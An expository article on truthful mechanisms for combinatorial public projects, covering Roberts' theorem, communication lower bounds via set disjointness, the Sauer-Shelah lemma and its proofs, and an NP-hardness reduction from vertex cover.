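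A mechanism with any finite approximation guarantee must also give every agent a positive weight. If agent 2 had weight zero, the planner could follow agent 1's preferences and choose a set that omits a resource worth a million times as much to agent 2.

The characterisation follows from Roberts' theorem because submodularity lets the values of sets of size k differ by any amounts. To produce given differences, the largest of which is D, we can start with a valuation in which the first resource adds mD, the next (m − 1)D, and so on down to D for the last, whichever resources they are. We then raise the value of each set of size k by its own amount between 0 and D, chosen to produce the required differences.

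The result is still submodular. A resource now adds between (m − k + 1)D and (m − k + 2)D to a set of size k − 1, and between (m − k − 1)D and (m − k)D to a set of size k, so it still adds more to the smaller set. Both ranges also fit between the unchanged contributions at the sizes just below and above. No contribution is negative.

For example, with three resources and k = 2, suppose {a, c} should be worth 7 more than {a, b}, and {b, c} should be worth 10 more than {a, b}. Then D is 10, and the initial valuation gives 30 to a single resource, 50 to a pair and 60 to all three. Adding the required differences to the values of the pairs gives 50 for {a, b}, 57 for {a, c} and 60 for {b, c}. Any other differences would also work with a suitable D.

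This freedom allows us to build a mechanism for the unrestricted setting. Each agent reports an arbitrary number for every set in the range. The planner converts each list into a submodular valuation with the same differences between sets, runs the original mechanism and charges its payments. The conversion adds the same constant to every number on an agent's list, which does not change the agent's favourite set at any given prices, so the new mechanism is truthful. By Roberts' theorem, it is therefore an affine maximiser.

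We still have to show that the original mechanism follows the same formula, even if its choice also depends on the agents' values for sets of other sizes. Suppose that it chooses S for some submodular valuations. One agent at a time, we replace these valuations with converted lists that keep all the differences between sets in the range, except that S gains ε on every other set. Each replacement makes every other set T worse relative to S, so by weak monotonicity the mechanism still chooses S. After the last replacement, the new mechanism chooses S too, so S maximises the affine formula for values within ε of the original ones. This holds for every positive ε, so S also maximises the formula at the original values.

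The argument requires all possible outcomes to contain the same number of resources. If the rule instead allows at most k resources, {a} and {a, b} may both be possible outcomes. No agent can value {a} more than {a, b}, so the differences between an agent's values for outcomes are no longer arbitrary. In *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*, Dobzinski notes that truthful mechanisms outside the VCG family might exist under this rule.

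The conversion also produces valuations that may take very many bits to write down, since every set of size k can have its own adjustment. It therefore does not cover every class of succinct valuations. According to Dughmi and Vondrák, Papadimitriou and colleagues' computational theorem concerns a particular succinct class. Buchfuhrer's single-agent theorem avoids the problem for coverage valuations multiplied by a positive number. A single agent always faces a fixed price list, and scaling up the agent's values makes the prices unimportant, so Roberts' theorem is not needed.

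### Agents who want one of two resources

Restricting the valuations agents can have may allow new truthful mechanisms. A mechanism that is truthful for all submodular valuations remains truthful if agents can have only some of them, since fewer lies are then possible. But a mechanism that is truthful for the restricted valuations may not be truthful for all submodular ones, as an example from Buchfuhrer shows. Each agent names one or two resources and has a value of 1 if the planner chooses at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. These valuations are submodular, but an agent can no longer slightly prefer one set to another.

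Buchfuhrer proves that no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism achieves a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) for such agents unless NP is contained in P/poly. Yet a simple vote achieves a ratio of 2. The planner counts how many agents name each resource, chooses the k resources with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed rule, and charges nothing.

An agent never gains by lying. An honest agent gives the named resources as much support as possible and gives their competitors none. If neither resource is among the top k after an honest vote, withdrawing or changing the vote cannot put either of them there. If at least one is, the agent already has the maximum value of 1.

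The ratio is 2 because the total number of votes for the resources in a set is between one and two times the set's social welfare. Each satisfied agent contributes at least one vote, and no agent casts more than two. The planner's set has the highest vote total of any set of size k, so its welfare is at least half of the best possible.

Suppose there are three agents and three resources, and k = 2. Agents 1 and 2 each accept either a or b, and agent 3 accepts only c. The votes are 2 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c, so the planner chooses {a, b} and satisfies two agents, while {a, c} would have satisfied all three. The set {a, c} is in the range, since the planner would choose it under other votes, so the mechanism is not maximal-in-range.

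Weights and bonuses cannot explain its choice either. If the rule were an affine maximiser, choosing {a, b} here would require the bonus of {a, b} to exceed that of {a, c} by at least agent 3's weight. Now suppose agents 1 and 2 want a or c, and agent 3 wants b. The planner chooses {a, c}, which requires the bonus of {a, c} to exceed that of {a, b} by at least the same weight. Both conditions can hold only if agent 3's weight is zero. Exchanging the agents' roles shows that all the weights are zero, so the formula would not depend on anyone's preferences.

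The vote stops being truthful when agents can value the options they like by different amounts. If an agent values a at 10 and b at 1, and the two compete for the last place, the agent does better by withholding its vote for b. A mechanism for such agents must account for the difference between 10 and 1, which tightens the constraints on prices.

*Computation and incentives in combinatorial public projects* (2010) examines a hierarchy of valuation classes, from very simple ones to all those in which a whole is never worth more than the sum of its parts. The table shows some results for polynomial-time algorithms from Buchfuhrer's thesis, which develops this comparison. It omits factors of m^ε, and the √m limits assume that NP is not contained in P/poly. An agent with several needs can use each resource for only one need and chooses the best assignment. For an agent with capped values, a set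 of resources is worth the sum of their separate values, up to a cap.

| Agents | Fast algorithm, honesty assumed | Fast maximal-in-range mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with several needs | 1 | 1 |
| Three agents with several needs | at most 1.5 | √m |
| Two agents with capped values | as close to 1 as desired | √m |
| Many agents who each want one of two resources | at most 1.58 | √m |

For two agents with several needs, a network-flow algorithm finds the best set exactly, so VCG is fast. A third agent makes exact optimisation NP-hard. With two capped agents, an algorithm can come within 1% of the best welfare in polynomial time, but a maximal-in-range mechanism cannot use a solution that is only nearly best. The √m limits in the last column apply to maximal-in-range mechanisms, not to truthful mechanisms in general. The difference can be large, since the vote replaces √m with 2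 in the last row.

### Bidders who care only about their own bundle

Auctions fall outside the characterisation for a different reason. A bidder is indifferent between any two allocations that give them the same bundle, whereas changing the chosen set in a public project can affect everyone.

This indifference allows an auction to be truthful without being an affine maximiser, as a deliberately bad example shows. Bidder 2 never receives or pays anything. If bidder 2 reports a value of r for a painting, the auctioneer offers the painting to bidder 1 for r². Neither bidder can gain by lying, since bidder 1 cannot affect the price and bidder 2 gets nothing whatever they report. But no affine maximiser allows a price that depends on the square of a report. This method would fail in a public project, because changing agent 1's price for a set may also change the set that agent 2 receives.

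*Towards a Characterization of Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, recovers most of Roberts' conclusion by adding a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, if the auction selects allocation x for one set of bidder values and y for another, at least one bidder's difference in value between x and y must have changed. Truthful mechanisms that satisfy the condition must be "almost" affine maximisers, meaning that exceptions are possible when some values are small.

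The auction with the painting violates the condition. Suppose bidder 1 values the painting at 5. If bidder 2 reports 2, the price is 4 and bidder 1 buys. If bidder 2 reports 3, the price is 9 and nobody gets the painting. Bidder 1's difference in value between these two allocations is 5 both times, and bidder 2's is 0, but the outcome changes. In Roberts' unrestricted setting, however, the condition can be assumed without loss of generality. Lavi adds that this also holds for auctions with two bidders in which the auctioneer must allocate every item.

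Some exceptions are less wasteful than this one. Dobzinski's paper notes that truthful mechanisms for auctions of identical items must be VCG-based if the auctioneer has to sell every item, but not if the auctioneer may keep some. In that case, "triage" mechanisms are truthful, lie outside the VCG family and come arbitrarily close to the best welfare, although they are not computationally efficient. In 2010, the only full characterisation Dobzinski could cite for an auction of this kind covered two bidders and needed an extra assumption about scaling. For combinatorial auctions with many bidders, he wrote, there was not even a good conjecture about which truthful mechanisms achieve good ratios.

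*The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* found that the technique behind the public-project theorem did not seem to apply to auctions. Researchers already knew that VCG-based auctions with submodular bidders need exponential communication to achieve an approximation ratio of m^(1/6), where m is the number of items. To extend such limits to all truthful auctions, Dobzinski stopped trying to characterise truthful mechanisms and studied the bidders' menus directly.

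## How much communication a truthful public project needs

A truthful public-project mechanism must find the best set in its range exactly, apart from any weights and bonuses, so the obvious way to save effort is to keep the range small. The communication theorem of Papadimitriou and colleagues rules this out for any mechanism with a good guarantee. The theorem can be proved by showing first that a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) requires a huge range, and then that finding the best set in a huge range requires a huge number of bits.

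### A good guarantee needs a huge range

Let k = √m, the case in which the block mechanism does worst, and let T be a random target set of k resources. Agent 1 values a set S by the number of target resources it contains, |S ∩ T|, and agent 2 values every set at zero. Agent 1's valuation is additive and therefore submodular. The best choice is T, worth √m, so a mechanism with an approximation guarantee of m^(1/2−ε) must choose a set that shares at least m^ε resources with T.

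A set S fixed in advance is very unlikely to do that. Each of its √m resources belongs to T with probability k/m = 1/√m, so S and T share one resource on average. For the chance that they share j or more, note that S has at most k^j/j! subsets of size j, and that T contains any particular one of them with probability at most (k/m)^j. The chance that T contains at least one is then at most

(k^j/j!) · (k/m)^j = (k²/m)^j/j! = 1/j!.

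If the range has N sets, on average at most N/j! of them share j or more resources with T. When N is smaller than j!, this average is below 1, so some target shares fewer than j resources with every set in the range, and the mechanism fails its guarantee there. With j set to m^ε, rounded up, the range must therefore contain at least j! sets, which eventually exceeds 2^(m^ε) and so grows faster than any polynomial in m. Buchfuhrer proves a version of this lemma in which k is somewhat larger than √m and each resource joins T independently.

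For m = 10,000 and k = 100, the exact probabilities are easy to calculate and give slightly better bounds than 1/j!.

| Guaranteed ratio | Resources the chosen set must share with T | Chance that one fixed set does | Sets the range must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 26% | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.32% | about 310 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.2 in 100 million | about 19 million |
| 5 | 20 | about 4 in 10^21 | about 2.6 × 10^20 |

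The ranges we know how to build are much larger than these lower bounds. Combining bundles of ten resources guarantees a ratio of 10 here, but the resulting range contains about 10^23 sets.

The lemma applies to any algorithm with a good guarantee, truthful or not. The greedy algorithm, for example, can select any of the roughly 10^242 sets of size 100, but it does not have to find the best one.

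### Finding the best set in the range

Suppose first that the mechanism is maximal-in-range and has N sets of size k in its range. Each of the two agents holds a private list of some of these sets, A for agent 1 and B for agent 2. The list determines the agent's valuation, which has the form used earlier to show that some submodular valuations have no short description. A set of fewer than k resources is worth its size, a set of more than k is worth k, and a set of exactly k is worth k if it is on the agent's list and k − ½ if it isn't. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) uses valuations of the same kind, on a different scale, for auctions. These valuations are submodular because the value added by one more resource never rises as the set grows. One more resource adds 1 to a set of fewer than k − 1 resources, 1 or ½ to a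 set of k − 1, ½ or 0 to a set of k, and nothing to a larger set.

A set on both lists has a social welfare of 2k, a set on only one list has 2k − ½, and a set on neither has 2k − 1. For example, suppose there are three transmitters, a, b and c, and k = 2. If agent 1 lists {a, b} and {a, c}, and agent 2 lists {a, c} and {b, c}, then {a, c} has a welfare of 4 and the other two pairs have 3.5 each. If agent 2 lists only {b, c}, all three pairs have a welfare of 3.5.

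If the lists have a set in common, a maximal-in-range mechanism must choose such a set. Each agent can then announce with one bit whether the chosen set is on their list, and the lists intersect exactly when both say yes. With two extra bits, the mechanism therefore solves set disjointness, a standard problem in communication complexity in which two parties each hold a subset of the same N items and must find out whether they have an item in common.

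*Hardness for Auctions via Communication Complexity* (Singla, 2022) gives a short proof that every deterministic protocol for disjointness needs at least N bits in the worst case. Consider the 2^N cases in which agent 2 holds exactly the items that agent 1 lacks, so the correct answer is always "disjoint". A protocol that never uses more than N − 1 bits has at most 2^(N−1) transcripts, so two of these cases must produce the same one. Call agent 1's list X in one case and Y in the other.

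The two cases can be mixed by giving agent 1 the list X and agent 2 everything outside Y. Each agent decides what to send based only on their own list and the bits sent so far. Since the two original cases had identical transcripts, the mixed case produces the same transcript, and the protocol again answers that there is no common item. The same happens if agent 1 holds Y and agent 2 holds everything outside X. But X and Y are different, so one of them contains an item that the other lacks. If X contains it, both agents hold it in the first mixed case, and if Y contains it, both hold it in the second, so the protocol's answer is wrong in at least one of them.

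A maximal-in-range mechanism with N sets in its range therefore needs at least N − 2 bits. Nisan and Segal give another reason so many bits are needed. They prove that any protocol that finds an optimal outcome must also reveal prices that support it, even if all agents are honest. At these prices, each agent likes the chosen set best, and no other set would bring in more money in total. When agent 2's list is the complement of agent 1's, every set in the range has the same welfare. Each agent's supporting prices must then equal that agent's own values, up to an added constant, so the messages have to reveal the whole list.

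In the example with 10,000 resources, a ratio of 10 requires about 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes, which is small by modern standards. The greedy algorithm might use nearly as many, since it can make two million value queries with answers of about eight bits each. A ratio of 5 requires at least 2.6 × 10^20 bits, or about 32 billion gigabytes. For larger problems, even modest guarantees are infeasible. With 100 million resources and k = 10,000, a ratio of 100 requires a range of at least 100! sets, or about 10^158.

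The two steps also limit maximal-in-range mechanisms that use a polynomial number of bits. The range of such a mechanism must have polynomial size, so j! is at most polynomial in m, and j grows at most about as fast as log m/log log m. The mechanism can therefore improve on √m by at most roughly that factor. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (2024) studies the corresponding trade-off for auctions.

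### Weights and bonuses

Truthful mechanisms can also be affine maximisers, which choose the S in the range that maximises c(S) + w₁v₁(S) + w₂v₂(S). The range must be just as large as before, because the counting argument depends only on which sets the mechanism can choose.

To adapt the second step, let agent i multiply every value by t/wᵢ, where t is the same for both agents. This is possible because a mechanism with any finite guarantee gives both agents positive weights, and the valuations stay submodular. The weights now cancel, and the mechanism maximises

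c(S) + t · (v_A(S) + v_B(S)),

where v_A and v_B are the original valuations based on the two lists. Apart from the bonuses, a set on both lists beats every other set by at least t/2. If t is more than twice the largest difference between bonuses, the mechanism must choose a set on both lists whenever there is one. Both agents know the mechanism's rules, so they can work out t without sending anything.

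The approximation guarantee ensures that the long messages aren't due to an astronomically large t, which would be needed if the bonuses were astronomically far apart. Suppose the mechanism chooses S when agent 1 has a target set and agent 2 values nothing. Agent 1's values range only from 0 to k, so no other set can have a bonus more than w₁k above that of S. The counting argument shows that the mechanism must choose a huge number of different sets for such targets. The agents can restrict their lists to these sets, and any t above 2w₁k is then enough. The weights can't be astronomically far apart either, because a mechanism that gave one agent almost no weight would fail badly whenever that agent had much more at stake than the other.

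By the characterisation, every truthful mechanism with a finite guarantee has this form when k = √m and m is large, which completes the proof. The characterisation describes how valuations determine the outcome, so the theorem covers mechanisms that ask many rounds of questions as well as those that collect one report from each agent. The theorem counts only the bits needed to choose the set, and calculating the payments may take more.

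### The cost of having to be exact

The valuations in the disjointness argument are easy to approximate. Every set of size k has a social welfare of at least 2k − 1, and the maximum is 2k. A planner who could rely on honest reports could therefore choose any set of size k without asking any questions, and would lose at most half a percent when k = 100. A truthful mechanism needs all the communication because it has to distinguish 2k from 2k − ½.

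The proof uses two families of valuations. Those with a target set force the mechanism to have a large range, because a small one would lose a lot of welfare. With the valuations that have lists, choosing from a large range requires a lot of communication, even though little welfare is at stake. If the agents were honest, the planner could avoid this communication by settling for a set that is nearly best.

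Proving a communication limit that holds even for honest agents requires valuations for which missing a common set substantially lowers welfare. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* constructs such valuations and again reduces from set disjointness. With suitable parameters, a listed set is worth 1 to an agent, while a set of the same size that has little in common with any listed set is worth about ¾. Sets close to a listed one have values in between, so the listed sets must overlap very little to keep their peaks in value separate. Even with this restriction, there can be exponentially many listed sets.

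If two agents have a listed set in common, choosing it gives a welfare of 2. If they don't, the planner can get at most about 1 + ¾, by choosing a set on one of the lists. The ratio of these two values gives the threshold of 8/7 for two honest agents. With many agents, the comparison is between a set that everyone lists and one that hardly anyone lists, which raises the threshold to 4/3. No such threshold for honest agents can exceed about 1.58, the ratio that the greedy algorithm achieves, whereas the limit for truthful mechanisms grows with m.

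### Preferences too long to write down

The communication theorem needs no unproved assumption, because it holds even with unlimited computing power. Tossing coins during the protocol doesn't make the same rule easier to compute, because, as Singla notes, disjointness is also hard for randomised protocols. The theorem doesn't cover mechanisms that choose the outcome at random, since the characterisation applies only to deterministic rules.

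The proof requires that agents can have very complicated preferences. A list takes N bits to write down, one for each set in the range. The bound is almost tight for these valuations, because agent 1 can send the whole list and agent 2 can then name the best set. In effect, the theorem means that the agents can do little better than send the list, which is itself exponentially long.

In *VC v. VCG* (2009), Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues consider it problematic to assume that preferences are exponentially long in practice. The theorem does not apply to succinct valuations, because agents can send them in full to a planner, who can run VCG given enough time.

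Restricting the planner to value queries often makes no difference. Buchfuhrer shows that a planner can reconstruct several types of succinct valuation from a polynomial number of value queries. If an agent's value for a set of resources is the sum of their separate values, up to a cap, m + 1 queries are enough, one for each resource and one for the full set.

Coverage valuations take more work. In the example with three transmitters, agent 1 values {a, b, c} at 6 and {a, c} at 5, so exactly one district is covered by b alone. Agent 1 values c at 3, so three districts are covered by a or b but not by c. One of these is covered by b alone and, by a similar subtraction, none is covered by a alone, so a and b both cover the other two. Repeating these subtractions gives the number of districts covered by each exact combination of transmitters, which is all the planner needs to know.

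With many resources, there are too many combinations to check. Buchfuhrer's algorithm therefore introduces the resources one at a time and keeps only the combinations that account for at least one element, so it never keeps more combinations than there are elements. For 100 resources and 1,000 elements, about 200,000 value queries are enough, although the valuation assigns values to about 10^30 sets.

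One exception is agents with several needs, who can use each resource for only one of them. Buchfuhrer constructs valuations of this type that have short descriptions, but when m is large, a planner cannot reliably identify them with 2^(m/4) demand queries, even using randomness. This result limits demand queries but not communication in general, because the agent could send the description.

The proof also needs at least two agents, however complicated their preferences are. The disjointness argument depends on dividing the information between two agents, neither of whom knows which sets the other has listed. A single agent would know the entire list and could name the best set.

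## Shattered sets and the Sauer-Shelah lemma

For succinct valuations, the only possible obstacle to a truthful mechanism is the planner's computation. A large range alone doesn't prove that finding the best set in it is hard, so Papadimitriou and colleagues looked within the range for a group of resources from which the mechanism can choose any combination. If finding the best combination within such a group is NP-hard, the mechanism has to solve an NP-hard problem exactly. The Sauer-Shelah lemma shows that every sufficiently large range contains such a group.

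### Shattering and VC dimension

A family of sets shatters a set E if every subset of E, including the empty set and E itself, is the intersection of E with some member of the family. Suppose there are five transmitters, a to e, the planner chooses two, and the mechanism's range consists of {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {d, e}. This range shatters {b, c}, because {b, c} contains both b and c, {a, b} contains only b, {c, d} contains only c, and {d, e} contains neither. It does not shatter {a, b}, because no set in the range contains a without b.

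The VC dimension of a family is the size of the largest set it shatters. Here it is 2, since shattering a set of three transmitters requires at least eight members and the range has only four.

If we draw each pair as a link between two points, this range forms a chain. The table compares it with two other ranges of four pairs, a ring and a star. The totals include the empty set, which every nonempty family shatters, and single transmitters. A family shatters a single transmitter if some members contain it and others don't.

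| Range | Members | Pairs it shatters | All sets it shatters | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d}, {d, e} | {b, c}, {c, d} | 8 | 2 |
| Ring | {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d}, {a, d} | {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d}, {a, d} | 9 | 2 |
| Star | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e} | none | 5 | 1 |

The star shatters no pair because all its members contain a, and each contains only one other transmitter.

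If the planner in the bundle mechanisms described earlier can choose any c bundles out of at least 2c, the mechanism's range has VC dimension c. A set containing one resource from each of c different bundles is shattered, because the planner can include any of these bundles and fill the remaining places with others. No larger set is shattered, because two resources from the same bundle always appear together and no outcome contains resources from more than c bundles.

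### The lemma and its proof

Write C(m, i) for the number of ways to choose i elements out of m. The Sauer-Shelah lemma concerns families of subsets of an m-element set. If such a family has more than

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d − 1)

members, it shatters some set of size d. The sum is the number of subsets with fewer than d elements. With five transmitters and d = 2 it is 1 + 5 = 6, so any seven sets of transmitters shatter at least one pair.

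Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published the lemma independently in 1972, and Shelah also credited Micha Perles. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, after whom the VC dimension is named, had published it slightly earlier in work on statistics.

*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) presents the lemma as a direct corollary of Pajor's lemma, the stronger statement that every family shatters at least as many sets as it has members. Pajor's lemma is proved by induction on the number of members. The base case holds because a family with one member shatters the empty set.

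Now suppose a family F has at least two members, and the statement holds for all smaller families. Since the members are different sets, some element x belongs to at least one of them but not to all. Let F₁ be the family of members that contain x, and F₀ the family of those that do not. Both are smaller than F, so they shatter at least |F₁| and |F₀| sets respectively.

None of these shattered sets contains x. A family can shatter a set containing x only if some of its members contain x and others don't, but every member of F₁ contains x and no member of F₀ does.

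F shatters every set that F₁ or F₀ shatters, because it includes all their members. If both shatter the same set E, then F also shatters E ∪ {x}, since F₁ supplies the subsets that include x and F₀ supplies the others. Each set that only one of them shatters therefore adds one to the number of sets F shatters, and each set that both shatter adds two. No set is counted twice, because the additional sets all contain x, while no set that F₁ or F₀ shatters does. F therefore shatters at least |F₁| + |F₀| = |F| sets.

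In the chain, for example, let x be b. The members that contain b are {a, b} and {b, c}, which shatter the empty set, {a} and {c}. The members that don't contain b are {c, d} and {d, e}, which shatter the empty set, {c} and {e}. The empty set and {c} are on both lists, so the chain also shatters {b} and {b, c}. This gives six of the chain's eight shattered sets, and the proof needs only four.

The Sauer-Shelah lemma follows by counting. If F has more members than there are sets with fewer than d elements, then F shatters more than that many sets, so at least one shattered set has d or more elements. Any subset of a shattered set is also shattered, so we can remove elements from this set to get a shattered set with exactly d elements.

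Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, proves the lemma by shifting. This method goes through the elements one at a time and deletes each from every member that contains it, unless the smaller set is already in the family. The number of members stays the same, and the family never shatters a set that it didn't shatter before. When no more deletions are possible, every subset of a member is also a member, so the family shatters all its own members, and the original family must have shattered them too. Shifting the chain in alphabetical order leaves the empty set, {c}, {d} and {e}. Sali and Yan (2026), in *More Shattering News*, show that the sets left after shifting in a fixed order are exactly those that the original family "order-shatters". This is a stricter form of shattering, under which the number of shattered sets always equals the number of members.

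The bound in the lemma cannot be lowered. The family of all sets with fewer than d elements has exactly C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d − 1) members, but it shatters no set of size d because no member is large enough to contain one.

In a public project, all the sets in the range have the same size k, but a large range can still shatter only very small sets. With 10,000 resources and k = 100, suppose the range consists of every set that contains 98 particular resources. There are about 49 million such sets. A shattered set cannot include any of the 98, because every set in the range contains them all. Each set in the range has only two other resources, so the range cannot shatter a set of three.

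### Exponentially large ranges

To derive the form of the lemma that the impossibility proof needs, suppose the range contains at least 2^(m^δ) sets for some constant δ > 0. Let d = m^α, where α is positive and smaller than δ, and ignore rounding. There are at most m^i sets of size i, so the sum in the lemma is at most

1 + m + … + m^(d−1) < m^d = 2^(m^α · log₂ m).

This is at most 2^(m^δ) if log₂ m ≤ m^(δ−α). Any positive power of m grows faster than log₂ m, so the inequality holds once m is large enough. The range then shatters a set of size m^α.

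The same calculation shows that a family of N sets shatters a set of size about log N/log m, which is the form Mossel and colleagues quote.

By the counting argument with random target sets, a mechanism that guarantees a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) has at least 2^(m^ε) sets in its range when k = √m and m is large. Its range therefore shatters a set of size m^α for any α below ε. This set may have far fewer than m elements, but m is only a fixed power of its size. A running time polynomial in m is therefore also polynomial in the size of the shattered set, as a reduction from an NP-hard problem requires.

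The number of resources m must be very large. If δ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the inequality log₂ m ≤ m^(δ−α) requires about 5 × 10^17 resources, and the shattered set then contains about 59 of them. A sharper bound on the sum, (em/d)^d, reduces the required number of resources only to about 2 × 10^17.

At smaller sizes we can apply the lemma directly. With 10,000 resources and k = 100, a ratio of 10 requires a range of roughly 20 million sets. This is more than 1 + 10,000, so the range shatters some pair. The lemma guarantees a shattered set of three only when the range has more than 1 + 10,000 + 49,995,000 sets, or about 50 million. The table gives the results for two larger ranges, again using the minimum sizes from the counting argument.

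| Resources | Guaranteed ratio | Sets the range must contain | Shattered set the lemma guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | about 20 million | 2 |
| 10,000 | 5 | about 2.6 × 10^20 | 6 |
| 100 million | 100 | about 10^158 | 23 |

A set of 23 resources has about 8 million subsets, which a computer can check one by one. The lemma therefore doesn't show that any of these ratios is computationally infeasible, and the argument works only as m grows without limit.

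A range may shatter a larger set than the lemma guarantees, because the lemma uses only the number of sets. With 10,000 resources, a planner who combines any ten of 1,000 bundles has about 10^23 possible outcomes. The lemma guarantees a shattered set of 7 resources, but the VC dimension is 10. The lemma also applies only when outcomes are sets, so auctions, which divide items among bidders, need other versions.

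### Finding a shattered set

The lemma proves that a shattered set exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. If the planner had a list of all N sets in the range, it could check each candidate set of size d against the list. There are at most N candidates for d up to log N/log m, but N is exponential in m^δ, so even reading the list would take too long.

*Total Functions* (Kleinberg, Korten and colleagues, 2021) classifies search problems that always have a solution and places the search for a shattered set above the level of NP. Unlike a solution to an NP problem, a proposed shattered set is not easy to check, because we must find a suitable member of the range for each of its subsets. This classification doesn't prove that the search is hard, but it explains why the usual methods for NP don't apply. Buchfuhrer avoids the search by treating the shattered set as advice that depends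 only on the mechanism and m, so his conclusion concerns P/poly.

Choosing a set at random is not a reliable alternative. By Pajor's lemma, a family of N sets shatters at least N of the 2^m possible subsets, so a uniformly random subset is shattered with probability at least N/2^m. In *Chapter 6*, Cheong (2011) calls this a probabilistic version of Sauer's lemma. The bound is useful for families that contain a sizeable fraction of all subsets, as in *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (2026), but 20 million sets are a negligible fraction of 2^10,000.

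*The Shortest Vector Problem in L_2 is NP-hard for Randomized Reductions* (Ajtai, 1997) studies lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its proof uses random blocks of elements instead of single elements. *On the Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector in a Lattice* (Micciancio, 1998) restates the underlying theorem for families whose members all have size k. The theorem requires m to lie between k² and some fixed power of k, and the family to have at least k^(ck) members for some constant c > 0.

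There are then constants β and γ between 0 and 1 for which we can draw k^β disjoint blocks at random, each with m/k^(1+γ) elements, so that the following holds with probability approaching 1 as k grows. For every labelling of the blocks with 0s and 1s, some member of the family contains exactly one element from each block labelled 1 and none from any block labelled 0.

The blocks thus act as the elements of a shattered set, although different members of the family may use different elements from the same block. An algorithm can draw the blocks without examining the family. Micciancio's later paper, *The Shortest Vector in a Lattice is Hard to Approximate*, calls the result "Ajtai's constructive variant of Sauer's lemma" and simplifies its proof.

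According to Mossel and colleagues, the 2008 work on public projects used both the Sauer-Shelah lemma and Ajtai's random version of it. When Ajtai's version applies, coin tosses can replace the advice, so the conclusion would concern BPP instead of P/poly. But Ajtai's version needs a much larger family of sets. For k = √m and a constant ratio r, the counting argument guarantees about (k/r)! sets, which is enough. For a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) with ε below ½, it guarantees only about (m^ε)! sets, which is too few for the theorem as Micciancio states it.

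Random blocks can fail when the family is too small. Suppose the range consists of all sets made up of 95 fixed resources and any five of another ten. This range shatters every set of five from those ten. A random block can be labelled both 0 and 1 only if it contains at least one of the ten and none of the 95. For any block size, this happens with probability at most 10/105, which is less than 10%.

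*NP-hardness of SVP in Euclidean Space* (Wan, 2026) removes the need for random choices for one specially constructed family of short vectors in a shifted lattice. Wan proved that a known group of the vectors' coordinates takes every pattern of 0s and 1s, which made Ajtai's hardness result deterministic. The proof relies on algebraic geometry specific to that family, so it does not show how to find shattered sets in the range of an arbitrary mechanism.

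## Why a fast truthful mechanism would solve NP-hard problems

If the range of a maximal-in-range mechanism shatters a set E of resources, the mechanism must find the best combination of resources in E whenever all the resources outside E are equally useful. In general, according to Mossel and colleagues, a VCG-based mechanism that nearly maximizes welfare in a large problem also exactly solves a smaller problem of the same kind. To complete the impossibility proof, we need valuations that make this smaller problem NP-hard.

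### Placing a graph on the shattered set

Maximum coverage, the problem of covering as many elements as possible with a limited number of sets, becomes easy when applied directly to E, although it looks like the natural candidate. Suppose each resource in E covers some elements and the other resources cover nothing. Picking the best t resources from E can be NP-hard if t is smaller than the size of E. But the planner picks k resources, and k is at least the size of E because some set in the range contains all of E. The mechanism can therefore cover every coverable element by taking all of E, then fill the remaining places arbitrarily.

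The choice becomes hard if taking each resource from E requires giving up something valuable. Buchfuhrer does this by making the resources outside E valuable too, so that each resource taken from E displaces one of them. One of his proofs uses vertex cover. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

Take a graph with as many vertices as E has resources, and match each vertex to a resource. A single agent has the following coverage valuation:

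- A resource in E covers the edges that meet at its vertex.
- A resource outside E covers one private element, which no other resource covers.

If the planner chooses c resources from E, the other k − c come from outside E and add 1 each. The social welfare of a set S is therefore

W(S) = k + (edges covered) − (vertices used).

Let q be the number of edges and τ the size of the smallest vertex cover. The highest possible welfare is k + q − τ, which the planner achieves by choosing a smallest vertex cover and filling the remaining places from outside E. To see that no set does better, suppose S uses c vertices and leaves u edges uncovered. Adding one end of each uncovered edge produces a vertex cover with at most c + u vertices, so τ ≤ c + u. The welfare of S is k + (q − u) − c, which is at most k + q − τ.

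Because the range shatters E, some set in the range contains a smallest vertex cover and nothing else from E. A maximal-in-range mechanism therefore reaches the maximum welfare, and the planner can find τ by subtracting the welfare of the chosen set from k + q.

A triangle has three vertices and three edges, and its smallest vertex cover has two vertices. The table shows the welfare of each possible choice when k = 10.

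| Vertices used | Edges covered | Resources from outside E | Welfare | Welfare if each edge counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

The highest welfare in the fourth column is 11, so τ = 10 + 3 − 11 = 2. The mechanism might reach 11 with a single vertex, which isn't a vertex cover, but the calculation is still correct, and adding one end of the uncovered edge gives a smallest cover. Buchfuhrer avoids the tie by counting every edge twice, as in the last column. Replacing an outside resource with one end of an uncovered edge then gains at least 2 and loses 1, so the best set always includes a vertex cover.

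This calculation requires the planner to choose exactly k resources. If the planner could also choose fewer, a mechanism could combine small covers with few outside resources and large covers with many. The welfare of the chosen set would then not be enough to compute the size of the smallest cover.

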